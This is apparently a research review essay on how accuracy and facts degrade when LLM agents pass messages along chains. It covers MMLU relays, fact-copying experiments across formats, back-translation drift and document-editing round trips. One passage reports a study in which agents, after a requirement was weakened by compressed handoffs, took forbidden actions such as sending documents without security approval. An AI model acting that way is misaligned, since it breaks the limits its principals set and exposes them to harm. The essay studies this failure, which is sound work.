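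But this model would also predict 41% for the chain of five, which scored 22.5%, so something else lowered accuracy between three agents and five. The extra agents may have rewritten good notes until the answer options disappeared. The division of labour may matter too. The last agent always picks the letter, so the additional roles in a chain of five have to fit in before it. The experiment therefore varied the number of handoffs and the agents' jobs together, and the figures can't separate the two effects.

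Two simple controls would help explain the loss. The first would let the first agent state its answer, while later agents still saw only messages. If accuracy then stayed near 90%, handoffs themselves would be almost harmless. The second would keep the order not to answer but have the first agent copy out the question and options before its analysis. If accuracy recovered, that would point to the missing question as a cause of the loss. Bu and colleagues' work on mathematics problems suggests that including the question would make a large difference. Both controls would be cheap, since all nine original conditions together cost between $85 and $95 in API fees.

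These results show that a chain can lose most of its accuracy when its messages omit what the last agent needs. Ao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, writing that reliability depends on how well communication preserves the content relevant to the decision. The results don't establish that each extra agent lowers accuracy by a fixed number of points. They also don't test the theorem that a network cannot beat an ideal reader, because an ideal reader would score close to 100% on such questions.

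### A score below guessing

Random errors spread evenly over the letters cannot explain a score of 22.5%, because under the four-option formula accuracy falls toward 25% but never below it. Accuracy in the two-option model of Liu and colleagues also never falls below its own limit.

The shortfall may be due to chance. Each of the 200 questions was run ten times. If all 2,000 runs were independent, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, and 22.5% would be clearly below 25%. If a chain always gave the same letter for the same question, there would in effect be only 200 observations, and the standard error would be about 3 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between these, so the evidence for a real effect is weak.

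If the effect is real, one likely cause is that language models often prefer a particular letter when they have little evidence for any answer. The 200 questions were balanced by subject, which doesn't guarantee that each letter was right 50 times. If A was the right answer to 45 of them, a chain that always answered A would score exactly 22.5%. Shuffling the options so that every letter was right equally often would remove this effect, because a chain that always chose the same letter would then score 25%.

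Unreadable answers could also push accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. An agent that receives a vague analysis without the answer options might reply that it cannot tell, or write a paragraph with no letter in it. If the scoring program counts such replies as wrong, a chain that guesses in 90% of runs and gives no readable answer in the other 10% scores 0.9 × 25% = 22.5%. Counting how often each letter was chosen, and listing the unreadable replies separately, would show which explanation is right. This matters in practice because a chain that reports it has lost the question is much safer than one that confidently gives a letter.

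### Changed probabilities and lost accuracy

Ao and colleagues also looked for a question-by-question link between accuracy and the posterior distortion in their theorem. The theorem concerns ideal readers, so they used gpt-4.1-mini's own probabilities in place of an ideal reader's.

The researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the tokens A, B, C and D when it wrote its final letter, and rescaled them to add up to 1. They also asked the intermediate agents, in a follow-up prompt, which letter they would choose if they had to answer immediately. For each question, the researchers calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the relay's final probabilities from the single agent's, averaged it over the runs, and compared it with the drop in accuracy on that question.

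The relay tended to lose more accuracy on questions where its probabilities moved further from the single agent's. The correlation was 0.72 for the chain of three and 0.44 for the chain of five. Squaring these values shows that a straight-line fit accounts for about 52% and 19% of the variation in accuracy loss, respectively.

Much of this correlation may be built into the measures, though. The single agent was right about 90% of the time, and a model that has just reasoned its way to an answer usually gives its letter a probability close to 1. Suppose the right answer is B and the single agent gives it 99%, with the rest split evenly. If the relay ends at 25% for each letter, the divergence is

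0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.25) + 0.01 × log₂(0.0033/0.25) ≈ 1.90 bits.

The relay's log loss on the same question is −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits, almost the same number. So on most questions the "distortion" is roughly the penalty for giving the right letter too little probability, and the drop in accuracy is roughly how often the relay answered wrong. The two would be correlated whatever caused the errors, including poor reasoning by the last agent from a good message.

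The correlation may be weaker for five agents because accuracy had fallen to about the level of guessing, so the drop in accuracy probably varied less between questions. The divergence could still vary a lot, depending on how confident the last agent was in its wrong answer. There were also fewer runs, which makes the figure for each question noisier.

Ao and colleagues say that the extracted probabilities are only proxies and that the plot should be read qualitatively. The probes of the intermediate agents may be more useful than the overall correlation because they give a separate divergence for each handoff. The first agent sees the question, so its probe should show what it would have answered if its instructions had let it. A large divergence between that probe and the second agent's would be direct evidence that the first message lost the answer.

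### Four probabilities instead of prose

In another condition, the three-agent chain passed on numbers. The first agent read the question and wrote only its probabilities for A, B, C and D, and the last agent chose the letter with the highest probability. On 50 questions, this chain scored 75.2%, against 58.1% for the prose relay. Ao and colleagues estimate that each stage lost about 2.8 points with probabilities and 8.5 with prose.

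When all agents work from the same evidence, an ideal posterior is a perfect message, because the reader ends up with the same posterior as the sender. When agents hold different evidence, probabilities can fail, as in the connector example, but they don't always. Chu and Shen gave three agents separate sensor readings of a machine, each 70% reliable and independent of the others given the machine's state. A formula that combined the agents' reported probabilities, with a correction for the evidence they shared, recovered the exact joint posterior for all 32 patterns of readings.

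However, the MMLU comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. An agent that writes down its probability for each option has answered the question, which the prose prompt forbade. A prose message reading "The answer is B" would have helped the final agent just as much. A fair comparison would either let the prose agent answer or use a structured format that doesn't reveal the answer.

The probability relay was also at a disadvantage because its prompt asked for only four numbers, which left gpt-4.1-mini no room for written reasoning. The single agent was told to think step by step. Some of the gap between the relay's 75.2% and the single agent's score may therefore come from the lack of written reasoning, which would have lowered accuracy before any message was sent. Comparing the answer the first agent rated most likely with the final answer would show how much accuracy, if any,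 the handoffs lost. The loss was probably small, because copying four numbers and picking the largest is easy.

The prose results also differ between the two samples: a three-stage prose relay scored 43.5% on the 200 questions and 58.1% on the 50. If the 50 were a random selection from the 200, the standard error of their average would be at most about 6 points, so a gap of 14.6 points is larger than chance would usually produce. Adding back three steps of loss at each of the two rates gives the same starting accuracy, since 75.2 + 3 × 2.8 and 58.1 + 3 × 8.5 both equal 83.6. If that was the starting accuracy on the 50 questions, they were harder than average for an agent that could see them but easier than average for the prose relay. Perhaps their wording made the options easier to recover from an analysis, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way.

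The number of runs is also puzzling. The chart comparing the two formats gives 750 observations per condition, or 15 per question, but the plan was 10 runs per question for the probability relay and 30 for the prose relay.

The 17.1-point advantage equals eight or nine questions out of 50. It is good evidence that a three-stage chain need not collapse when later agents can't see the question, but much weaker evidence that numbers are a better medium than sentences.

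### The October revision

On 31 October 2026, Ao and colleagues issued a revision under the same title that replaced the March version's MMLU experiment and theorems with a different model. Citations of the fall to 22.5% therefore refer to the March version, and the revision does not answer the questions about missing runs and differing samples.

The main results in the March model concern agents that all work from the same evidence, and the aim is to find how accurate the final answer can be. In the new model, each specialist has its own records and sends a short report to a coordinator, who can consult the records before completing a plan. The aim is to choose reports that let the coordinator complete the plan correctly with little further work.

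Their example is a service centre with regular capacity for eleven of its twelve appointments. Each appointment's record names an outside provider, if there is one, and one provider is enough to complete the schedule. A specialist can send a one-bit report on whether a particular provider is available, or on whether any provider is. If the first kind of report is positive, the coordinator can finish at once. A positive report of the second kind doesn't name the provider, but the coordinator learns from it which record to open. Both reports are accurate and equally short, but the second leaves the coordinator with more work.

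For a broad class of such problems, Ao and colleagues prove that each specialist needs only one of two kinds of report. A location report names the most likely resources and groups all other cases together, including the case where there is no resource. A status report keeps "none" separate but names one fewer resource. Specialists with identical records may do best with different instructions. For example, consider a case where one extra provider is enough, each report is a single bit, a record has no provider 40% of the time, and the most likely provider appears 10% of the time. In the best design, exactly two specialists send status reports and the others each report on one named provider, however large the team is.

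They also prove that reports chosen to maximise immediate success can greatly increase the remaining work. In one family of cases with k² appointments, the average number of records the coordinator must read after such reports grows in proportion to k, whereas status reports would have required reading at most one. The MMLU relay had no equivalent of this second stage. Its last agent had to answer from the message, and an agent that noticed the options were missing could not go back for them.

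### Other multiple-choice tests

No one seems to have published a repeat of the MMLU relay that uses current models and hides the question from later agents. Several papers from 2026 run chains of agents on multiple-choice tests, and the results look very different when later agents can see the question.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested a chain of four agents on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions with four options each. The first agent solved the problem. Each later agent saw the original question and the previous agent's response, which it checked and corrected. In the serial version, each later agent waited for the previous agent's complete response. In the streaming version, agents passed on each reasoning step as soon as they had written it. The scores are averages over three runs.

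| Model | Single agent | Serial chain | Streaming chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.67% | 85.86% | 87.37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.95% | 75.08% | 80.30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.02% | 77.61% | 79.63% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the serial chain gained 2.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, lost 2.9 with GPT-5.4 and gained 8.6 with GLM-5.2. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so the first two changes amount to about four and six questions. None of the changes is close to a loss of 49.5 points at one handoff. The chains did more reasoning in total than a single agent, which could account for the gains.

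An agent's reading order still mattered. Yang and colleagues describe a question about identifying an organic acid from its spectra, where the first agent ruled out the correct option, B. In the serial version, the second agent spotted a physical error in the argument for D, then repeated it in different words. It accepted the rejection of B without checking it and answered D. In the streaming version, the second agent went through all four options itself and chose B.

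To test this more systematically, they wrote a correct and a misleading version of each of four reasoning steps for that question, then ran the second agent 100 times on each of several mixtures. Streaming did 24 points better than the serial version when only the late steps were misleading, and about 35 points worse when only the early steps were. Because the test used a single question, it doesn't show how common such effects are, but it does show that a bad message can mislead an agent even when the agent sees the question.

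*Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) comes closer to the MMLU design in one respect. Its helper agent writes a message for a second agent and is told not to answer the question, but the second agent can see the question too. With Qwen3-1.7B as the second agent, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 70.5% on 742 school-level science questions from OpenBookQA, and from 72.6% to 73.9%, a gain of only four questions, on 299 from ARC. The study counts unreadable answers as invalid, so part of the improvement could come from cleaner formatting.

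These results help separate the effects of the two restrictions in the MMLU relay. Telling an agent not to answer did no visible harm when the next agent had the question. In the probability relay, hiding the question did limited harm when the first agent could answer. Accuracy collapsed in the prose relay, which combined both restrictions. The combination may therefore explain the collapse, but the models and questions differ between the studies, so the controls described above would need to test this. The hypothesis agrees with Zeng, who attributes such collapses to stages that transform content rather than to relaying itself.

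When the second agent can see the question, it often doesn't need the helper's message. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* also tested a rule for deciding when to skip that message. With a larger pair of models, the rule skipped it for 79% of 1,172 ARC questions, and accuracy did not change. On 744 OpenBookQA questions, the rule skipped 75% of the messages, and accuracy fell by about a quarter of a percentage point.

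*J-Comm* (2026) compares sending messages between agents as ordinary text with sending them through a latent channel, which passes on a model's internal numerical states without turning them into words. Text scored 45.96% on GPQA-Diamond and the latent channel 54.55%. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, the scores were 78.55% and 80.52%. The gap on GPQA-Diamond suggests that putting intermediate work into words can reduce accuracy on hard questions, but the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy either channel loses relative to an agent working alone.

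*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) locates the loss more directly, in tasks that are not multiple choice. It follows chains of eight agents, in which each agent leaves a note for the next, in simulated worlds where the researchers know what the note should contain. All six models lost something at the handoffs. Most of the loss occurred because each agent wrote its note from the previous note, and most of it disappeared when the agent writing the note could read the full record.

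## Passing twelve facts through six handoffs

In the MMLU relay, the first agent had to analyse a question without answering it, so either the handoffs or the task itself could have caused the collapse. Zeng gave each agent the much simpler job of passing on everything in the message it received, and measured how many facts remained.

### Briefs, formats and models

A program wrote each brief from a template and twelve facts about a software migration, an incident response or a logistics job. A software brief might name a ticket's owner and reviewer, set a deadline and a budget, and forbid one kind of rollback. The values were fictional, so no model could supply a missing one from its training. The program also kept the list of facts, so Zeng could score every message against it instead of relying on another model's judgment.

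The first agent read the brief and rewrote it in an assigned format. Five more agents followed, each of which saw only the previous message and had to reissue all of it in the same format. The sixth message went to a grader, which makes six handoffs. There were five formats:

- free prose, with no rules about wording
- careful prose, with an instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes word for word
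- JSON, a common data format, with six fixed keys (title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions)
- triples, with a subject, a predicate and an object on each line, such as "ticket | owner | Felix Okafor"
- key-value lines, such as "ticket_owner: Felix Okafor", where the agents chose the keys

In each chain, the same model played all six agents. The weak model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters, or learned weights. Zeng ran a compressed version of it, which stores each weight in about four bits, on a single graphics card. The strong model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) released on 24 April, according to its model card. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) reports that it has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them at a time. It is the faster and cheaper of the two V4 models, so "strong" here means much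 stronger than the Qwen model, not the best available.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash also graded every message, including those from the weak model. If each model had graded its own chains, a low score could have meant either poor relaying or poor reading. The grader saw one message and twelve questions, and could answer "UNKNOWN" if the message didn't contain a fact. A program then compared its answers with the list. The main measure, question recall, is the share of correct answers. For the other measure, verbatim recall, a program directly checks whether the wording of each fact still appears in the message.

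Verbatim recall can miss a fact that a key-value line states correctly in different words. In the strong model's final messages, question recall for that format was 8.3 points higher than verbatim recall. With the weak model, question recall was 3 to 5 points lower than verbatim recall in three formats. A likely reason is that some messages kept a name but attached it to the wrong role.

### Near-perfect copying by the strong model

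With the strong model, the grader could still recover at least 97.3% of the facts from the sixth message in every format. Careful prose kept all of them, JSON kept 99.8%, and key-value lines kept the fewest.

Most of the small loss occurred when the first agent converted the brief. The 100 briefs contained 1,200 facts in total. With key-value lines, about 32 of these could not be recovered from the first message, and that number hardly changed over the next five messages. Free prose was the only format that declined steadily, and it lost 0.4 percentage points, or about five facts, between the first message and the sixth.

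Zeng also fitted a decay rate to each format using the log-odds that a fact survives, a scale that greatly stretches differences near 100%. On this scale, free prose declines slightly faster with the strong model (0.295 per handoff) than with the weak one (0.271), although it actually lost 0.4 points with the strong model and 21.8 with the weak one. The raw losses are a much better guide to how well a strong chain works.

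A recall of 97.3% means that the average brief had lost about a third of a fact, not that 97.3% of briefs arrived complete. If the losses were independent, about 28% of briefs would lack at least one of their twelve facts, which could matter in a job where any omission is serious. Careful prose avoided this problem with shorter messages, which averaged 143 tokens against 194 for JSON. The strong model also used about four times as many hidden reasoning tokens to write JSON. Counting both messages and reasoning, careful prose used about 63% fewer tokens.

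To test whether extra work would cause more mistakes, Zeng had each agent first explain which part of the handoff was most urgent, then reissue the handoff as before. The agents wrote 24% to 53% more tokens, but final recall barely changed. In careful prose it was unchanged for all 60 briefs, and the largest change in any other format was a drop of 0.4 points. Allowing for sampling error and the number of comparisons, Zeng estimates that any effect is at most 1.8 points in either direction.

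However, a program removed the analysis before passing the message on, and the rest of the message still had to contain the whole brief. The test therefore added work without giving the agents any reason to leave facts out. In the MMLU relay, the next agent received only the analysis. Zeng didn't run the version with added work on the weak model, which had far more room to get worse.

A second strong model, mimo-v2.5-pro, gave similar results when measured by verbatim recall. Between the first message and the sixth, recall went from 99.9% to 99.5% for careful prose, from 99.9% to 100% for JSON, and from 96.4% to 95.1% for free prose. An interruption in the API budget left this run incomplete, with 66 to 76 full chains per format, but its results still make it unlikely that the near-perfect copying was peculiar to DeepSeek's model or arose because the same model wrote and graded the messages.

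### First-encoding loss and later drift

The weak model did worse in every format. After six handoffs, its question recall ranged from 81.7% for careful prose to 61.2% for triples, so the average message had lost between two and five of its twelve facts. On the same 50 briefs, the gap between the best and worst formats was 2.3 points with the strong model and 20.5 with the weak one. Only 1% of the weak model's JSON messages were invalid, so broken syntax was not the cause.

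Two opposite effects explain most of the differences between formats. The weak model had trouble turning prose into a rigid structure, but JSON lost the least in later handoffs. The grader recovered 96.2% of the facts from the first message in careful prose, but only 80.0% in JSON and 76.5% in key-value lines. Over the next five handoffs, JSON lost 4.7 percentage points, while key-value lines lost 14.2, careful prose 14.5, triples 20.7 and free prose 21.8. JSON therefore rose from fourth of the five formats after the first message to second after the sixth.

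Verbatim recall shows much the same pattern without relying on the grader:

| Format, weak model | First message | Sixth message | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful prose | 94.7% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 16.6 |
| JSON | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% | 18.5 |
| Key-value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 13.2 |

In these results, a constant rate of decline is a reasonable assumption for careful prose but not for JSON. Because a reader can hardly ever guess an invented name or number, a constant rate would mean that each handoff keeps the same fraction of the remaining facts. Measured by question recall, the first agent using careful prose kept 96.2% of the facts, and later agents kept an average of 96.8% of what they received. With JSON, the first agent kept 80.0% and later agents kept about 98.8%. Someone who measured only the first JSON message and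 assumed a constant rate would predict a final recall of 0.8⁶, or 26%, but actual recall was about 75%.

Zeng checked in two ways whether JSON seemed stable only because the most fragile facts had already been lost at the first step. Key-value lines lost a similar number of facts at that step but drifted three times as much afterwards. Among facts that were correct in the first message, 94% were still correct in the sixth with JSON, compared with 74% to 85% in the other formats.

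The proposed explanation is that the fixed keys give each fact a stable place. An agent that finds a name under "people" can put it back under "people", whereas agents writing key-value lines may rename the key and gradually change its meaning. This is plausible, but Zeng tested only one format with fixed keys. The stability could also come from JSON's nested structure or from the large amount of JSON in models' training data.

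Careful prose still finished 6.3 points ahead of JSON, though the uncertainty interval (1.0 point behind to 13.0 ahead) includes a tie. Careful prose was losing about 2.9 points per handoff and JSON about 0.9. At those rates, JSON would catch up after roughly three more handoffs, which agrees with Zeng's estimate of nine or ten in total, but this is an extrapolation because no chain was that long. Zeng also suggests having a strong model write the first JSON message and cheaper models relay it. This might avoid most of both losses, but Zeng did not test it.

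Grader errors could account for some of the apparent loss at the first step, because Zeng did not test the grader on the original brief. The effect is probably small. The grader answered at least 97.3% of questions correctly from the strong model's messages in every format, so it misread at most 2.7% of the facts in well-formed text.

### A wrong name in the third message

Zeng also tested whether structured messages help a chain recover from errors. The weak model relayed 40 briefs in each of the five formats, making 200 chains. A program copied each chain's third message and replaced the owner's name wherever it appeared with a plausible name from outside the brief, such as Hassan Petrov for Felix Okafor. Each chain then continued for three more messages in two versions, one from the original message and one from the altered copy. The versions had the same history before the change, so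 any systematic difference between them came from the replaced name.

The program could make the swap in 164 chains, because the owner's name had already disappeared from the others. The wrong name was still in the final message in 83% of chains with key-value lines, 97% with JSON and 100% with careful prose, and the other two formats were in between. The grader named the wrong person as owner somewhat less often, in 76% to 86% of chains. In the unaltered versions, the true name remained in 86% to 100% of chains. The weak model copied false names about as reliably as true ones. Key-value lines dropped the error most often, but they also lost the most facts overall.

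The fourth agent could not tell from what it saw that "Hassan Petrov owns the ticket" was wrong. Its instructions were to pass on every fact, so the more closely it followed them, the more likely the error was to survive.

A more capable agent could not have repaired the name either, because the program had replaced every copy and no other fact in the brief implied who the owner was. If Y is the true owner and M₃ is the altered message, M₃ contains practically no information about Y. By the data-processing inequality, the later messages cannot contain more. Even an agent that knew the name was wrong could only guess at another. To recover the true name, an agent would need access to the source or new outside information, for example from looking up the ticket.

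Error-correcting codes address this problem with redundancy. If a sender writes a name three times and one copy changes in transit, the receiver can use the version that appears twice. Ordinary text is sometimes redundant too. If a brief mentions 40 servers in four batches of ten and a later message changes the batch size to fifteen, a careful agent can notice that the numbers conflict and may be able to correct the error. Zeng did not test errors of this kind. The paper's title calls relays "not corrective", but the experiment supports that claim only for errors that no relay could have corrected, as Zeng acknowledges.

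The wrong name also did not noticeably damage the other eleven facts. The evidence is strongest for JSON and triples, where the data rule out an average loss of more than about 3 points. For free prose, the loss could be as high as 13 points, or more than one fact per brief. Other errors might spread more, because little else depends on an owner's name. A wrong date, for example, might lead later agents to adjust a whole schedule.

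Errors can persist even when later agents do get new evidence. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, each agent explored a simulated world before writing its own note, so it could discover that the note it inherited was wrong. Agents using gpt-6.1-sol corrected a wrong statement in their next note in 16% of cases and repeated it in 60%. With gpt-6-astra, the figures were 20% and 49%. In most of the remaining cases, the agents left the subject out of the next note.

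### What a collapse requires

Zeng concludes that passing text along a chain doesn't inherently cause collapse, and that collapse requires either a weak model or a task that transforms the content. The first claim is well supported. Six agents relayed twelve facts with almost no loss, so the number of handoffs alone can't explain why accuracy in the MMLU relay fell to chance after four.

The claim about transforming tasks needs other evidence, because Zeng never asked the strong model to condense or interpret a brief. The MMLU relay fits the claim, since both of its models could answer the questions on their own, but the simulated worlds provide a more direct comparison. On the ten worlds where gpt-6.1-sol lost most at handoffs, a single agent that played eight rounds averaged 4.24 out of 5 in the last four. Chains of eight agents scored 4.29 when each agent received the complete record of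 earlier rounds, but only 1.65 when each received a 300-character note written by the agent before. Repeatedly condensing the record therefore removed more than half the score, although passing it on in full caused no measurable loss. These ten worlds exaggerate the typical loss. Across all 56, the chains with notes scored 3.77 and the single agent 4.41. The agents also had to work out the rules they were writing down, which is harder than summarising a finished brief.

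Requirements can weaken in the same way. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in simulated office tasks where an unmet condition, such as a missing security approval for sending out a document, should have blocked an action. The condition remained binding every time the handoff carried it unchanged. After compression over several steps, it was no longer binding in 97.2% of 72 cases. Sometimes the message still mentioned the approval but described it as a formality.

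In a related test, Sun and colleagues restored the full condition to 64 messages, most of them damaged. The next agent's rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero, so it could use the condition when the message contained it. But the researchers supplied the unchanged conditions themselves, and a single model call simulated the whole series of compressions. The study therefore shows that rewriting can weaken a requirement, but provides less evidence about how real chains of separate agents behave.

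"Transforming" may also be too broad a term. Converting a brief from prose to JSON is a transformation, and the strong model did it almost without loss. The harmful tasks in these studies either let an agent decide what to leave out or gave it too little space to keep everything. This fits the theory, in which rewording is harmless as long as a reader can still tell apart the cases that need different answers.

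The evidence about weak models is also limited, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen2.5-1.5B differ in developer, training, size, numerical precision and the software that ran them. Zeng attributes the gap to capability but describes it as a bundle of these differences. Compression to four bits per weight may account for some of the weak model's errors. Testing several sizes of one model family at the same precision would show how quickly the losses shrink as models improve. Even the weak model kept between three fifths and four fifths of the facts, a much milder decline than in the MMLU relay.

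A strong model that only has to copy text can also fail if the text is hard to copy. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings of two symbols and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. All three made mistakes on a substantial share of inputs, and they often copied well below 50% of the longer ones perfectly. The researchers deliberately chose repetitive strings. They suggest that a model copies by finding an earlier passage that resembles what it has just written and continuing from there, which goes wrong when many passages look alike.

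Zeng's briefs avoided this problem because they were short and full of distinctive names and numbers. The scoring was also more lenient, because a message could contain small slips and still preserve all twelve facts. Exact copying matters more for legal clauses or access keys, where one wrong character can be serious. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models on contracts, scientific papers, code and random keys, and found that models sometimes substitute a plausible but wrong token in the middle of a passage or keep copying past its end.

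Such slips are more likely to matter in longer texts. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes how even a small chance of error at each step makes the probability of a perfect output fall exponentially with length. If a model miscopied one token in 10,000, a message of 143 tokens would come through unchanged 98.6% of the time, and a document of 10,000 tokens only about 37% of the time. Near-perfect recall on short briefs therefore doesn't guarantee the same for long contracts or reports, even when every agent is told to change nothing.

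## Repeated rewriting in translations, documents and reports

Zeng's agents only had to pass on a brief, which a strong model did almost without loss. Many real stages have to translate a text, reorganise it or draw conclusions from it. Rewriting can omit a detail or replace it, often with a more typical word or value. Later inferences can also build on an error, so that sound reasoning leads to a false conclusion.

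### A news story in and out of Thai

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, so a full chain had 200 stages. Each stage received only the text from the stage before. The texts were 100 to 200 words long, with 150 each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, did most of the translating.

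One news item reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a car worth £50,000. In the version produced by ten round trips through Thai with the Llama model, a bus received a $50,000 fine because a large rock fell from it. After 100 round trips, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a large rock, and there was an explosion. The model had omitted the driver, substituted a rock for the slabs and dollars for pounds, and invented the explosion. Rocks and dollars are probably more common in its training data than slabs and pounds.

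Mohamed and colleagues tracked such changes with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and checks each against a reference, here the original text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the checking. The score is the share of claims in the new text that the original supports, so a text that loses half its facts and keeps the rest intact can still score 100%. FActScore therefore detects substitutions and inventions but largely misses omissions. The researchers also measured word overlap, which falls when details drop out but also when a translator uses a harmless synonym.

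The table gives the average slope of FActScore for the news texts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Intermediate language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These slopes are useful for ranking the languages but not for estimating the total loss. A score that starts at 1 and falls by 0.038 per round trip would reach zero after about 26 round trips, so the figure can't be an average over all 100. The standard errors are also large, roughly half the size of the slopes.

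Mohamed and colleagues expected languages that resemble English in script and vocabulary to do best, and French, German and Dutch did. Script alone can't be the reason, because Vietnamese also uses the Latin alphabet but did worse than Chinese with Mistral. The researchers suggest that models distort a language more if their training data contained less of it. This fits the results, but the researchers did not measure it.

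Scores fell nearly to zero in longer loops. When each round went through French and Thai before returning to English, with a randomly chosen model for each step, the score was 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. With Chinese and German added, it was 0.054 after ten rounds and also 0.04 after 100. The researchers conclude that more languages speed up distortion, but the longer loop also had five translations per round instead of three, so ten rounds meant 50 translations rather than 30. In both loops, almost all the loss came in the first ten rounds, so a constant rate of loss would describe the full chain poorly.

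The results depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable next word. In a test where Llama translated 30 news texts into French and back, the score at a temperature near zero dipped slightly in the first two round trips and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. A likely explanation is that without randomness the same text always gets the same translation, so once a round trip returns its own input, every later one will too. At higher temperatures, each round trip can introduce new mistakes.

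The errors varied with temperature in a story about UEFA, European football's governing body, fining the English and Irish football associations over booing during their national anthems. The version at near-zero temperature still reported this after 100 round trips. At a temperature of 0.75, the text said the anthems themselves were to blame and described them as offensive. At 1, it mentioned only sanctions over "incidents" before the match. This last version omits the booing and the fines but states nothing false, so its FActScore would hardly fall.

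A stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail also preserved more than the standard prompt in the main experiments. Facts also disappeared when the models rephrased English texts 100 times, so the decline doesn't depend on translation. Adding a third model, Gemma-2-9B, slowed the loss in translation, which Mohamed and colleagues attributed to its slightly larger size, but the mixture of all three models did worst in the rephrasing test.

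All three models have between seven and nine billion parameters. Zeng's strong model copied much better than the weak one, so frontier models would probably lose far less in these chains, at least through languages they know well.

### Edits that should cancel out

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, tested much stronger models. The researchers gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each model had to make a complicated edit and then undo it. One task was to split an organisation's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original document, so the researchers could score the result without writing a reference answer for every edit.

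Each chain had ten such round trips, or 20 edits. For every edit, the model started a new session and received the current document, the instruction and some related but irrelevant files. It did not receive the original. For each field, a program extracted the document's contents and compared them with the original's. In a recipe, 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter counted as the same, while 800 g lowered the score.

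| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Losses varied widely by field. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98% after 20 edits, the score at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for such work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that score in only 11 of the 52 fields.

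The decline slowed as the chains went on. If GPT-5.4 had lost the same fraction in every round trip as in the first, it would have ended at about 56% instead of 71.5%. One reason may be that the average combines documents that lose little with documents that lose a lot. Suppose half the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 10% per round trip. The average is 95% after one round trip. If it kept falling by 5% each time, it would reach 60% after ten, but the actual average would be 67%. GPT-5.4 continued to decline in longer chains, falling to 58.7% when the researchers extended them to 100 edits.

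Individual chains declined less smoothly than the averages. A model would often reconstruct a document almost perfectly several times and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains and 55% of GPT-5.4's had had at least one such drop. A short trial can easily miss these drops, since only 6.5% of Gemini's chains had one in the first round trip.

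Laban and colleagues also separated omissions from other damage by counting items, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after each round trip. They classed any fall in number as deletion and all remaining loss as corruption. Weaker models' losses were mostly deletion, while frontier models' were mostly corruption. Of these studies, this one gives the best evidence that the type of error changes as models improve. But "corruption" includes both changed amounts and misplaced items, and it doesn't show whether a new value was more typical than the old one. The count would also miss a deletion if the model invented another item in its place.

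Larger documents made the problem worse. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, caused more damage than local changes to wording.

Four GPT models scored about six points lower on average when they had tools to read and write files and run code, even though such tools in principle let a model change one line and leave the rest alone. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models often rewrote files themselves instead of running code, and using tools at least doubled the text they had to read. Laban and colleagues used a basic setup and say that a better one might work better.

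Round-trip scores may somewhat understate the true losses, because a model that does only part of an edit has less to undo. A GPT-5.4 judge classed about one edit in six as only partly carried out. The scores also don't separate damage caused by the edit from damage caused by its reversal.

In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers respond to discussion of their paper. They describe the benchmark as a stress test of delegation with little human checking, not a measure of overall capability, task success or user outcomes. They put the loss for strong models at 19% to 34% over 20 edits, and at under 1% for Python. They say production systems can reduce such damage with verification and specialised tools, which is likely, but they don't measure by how much.

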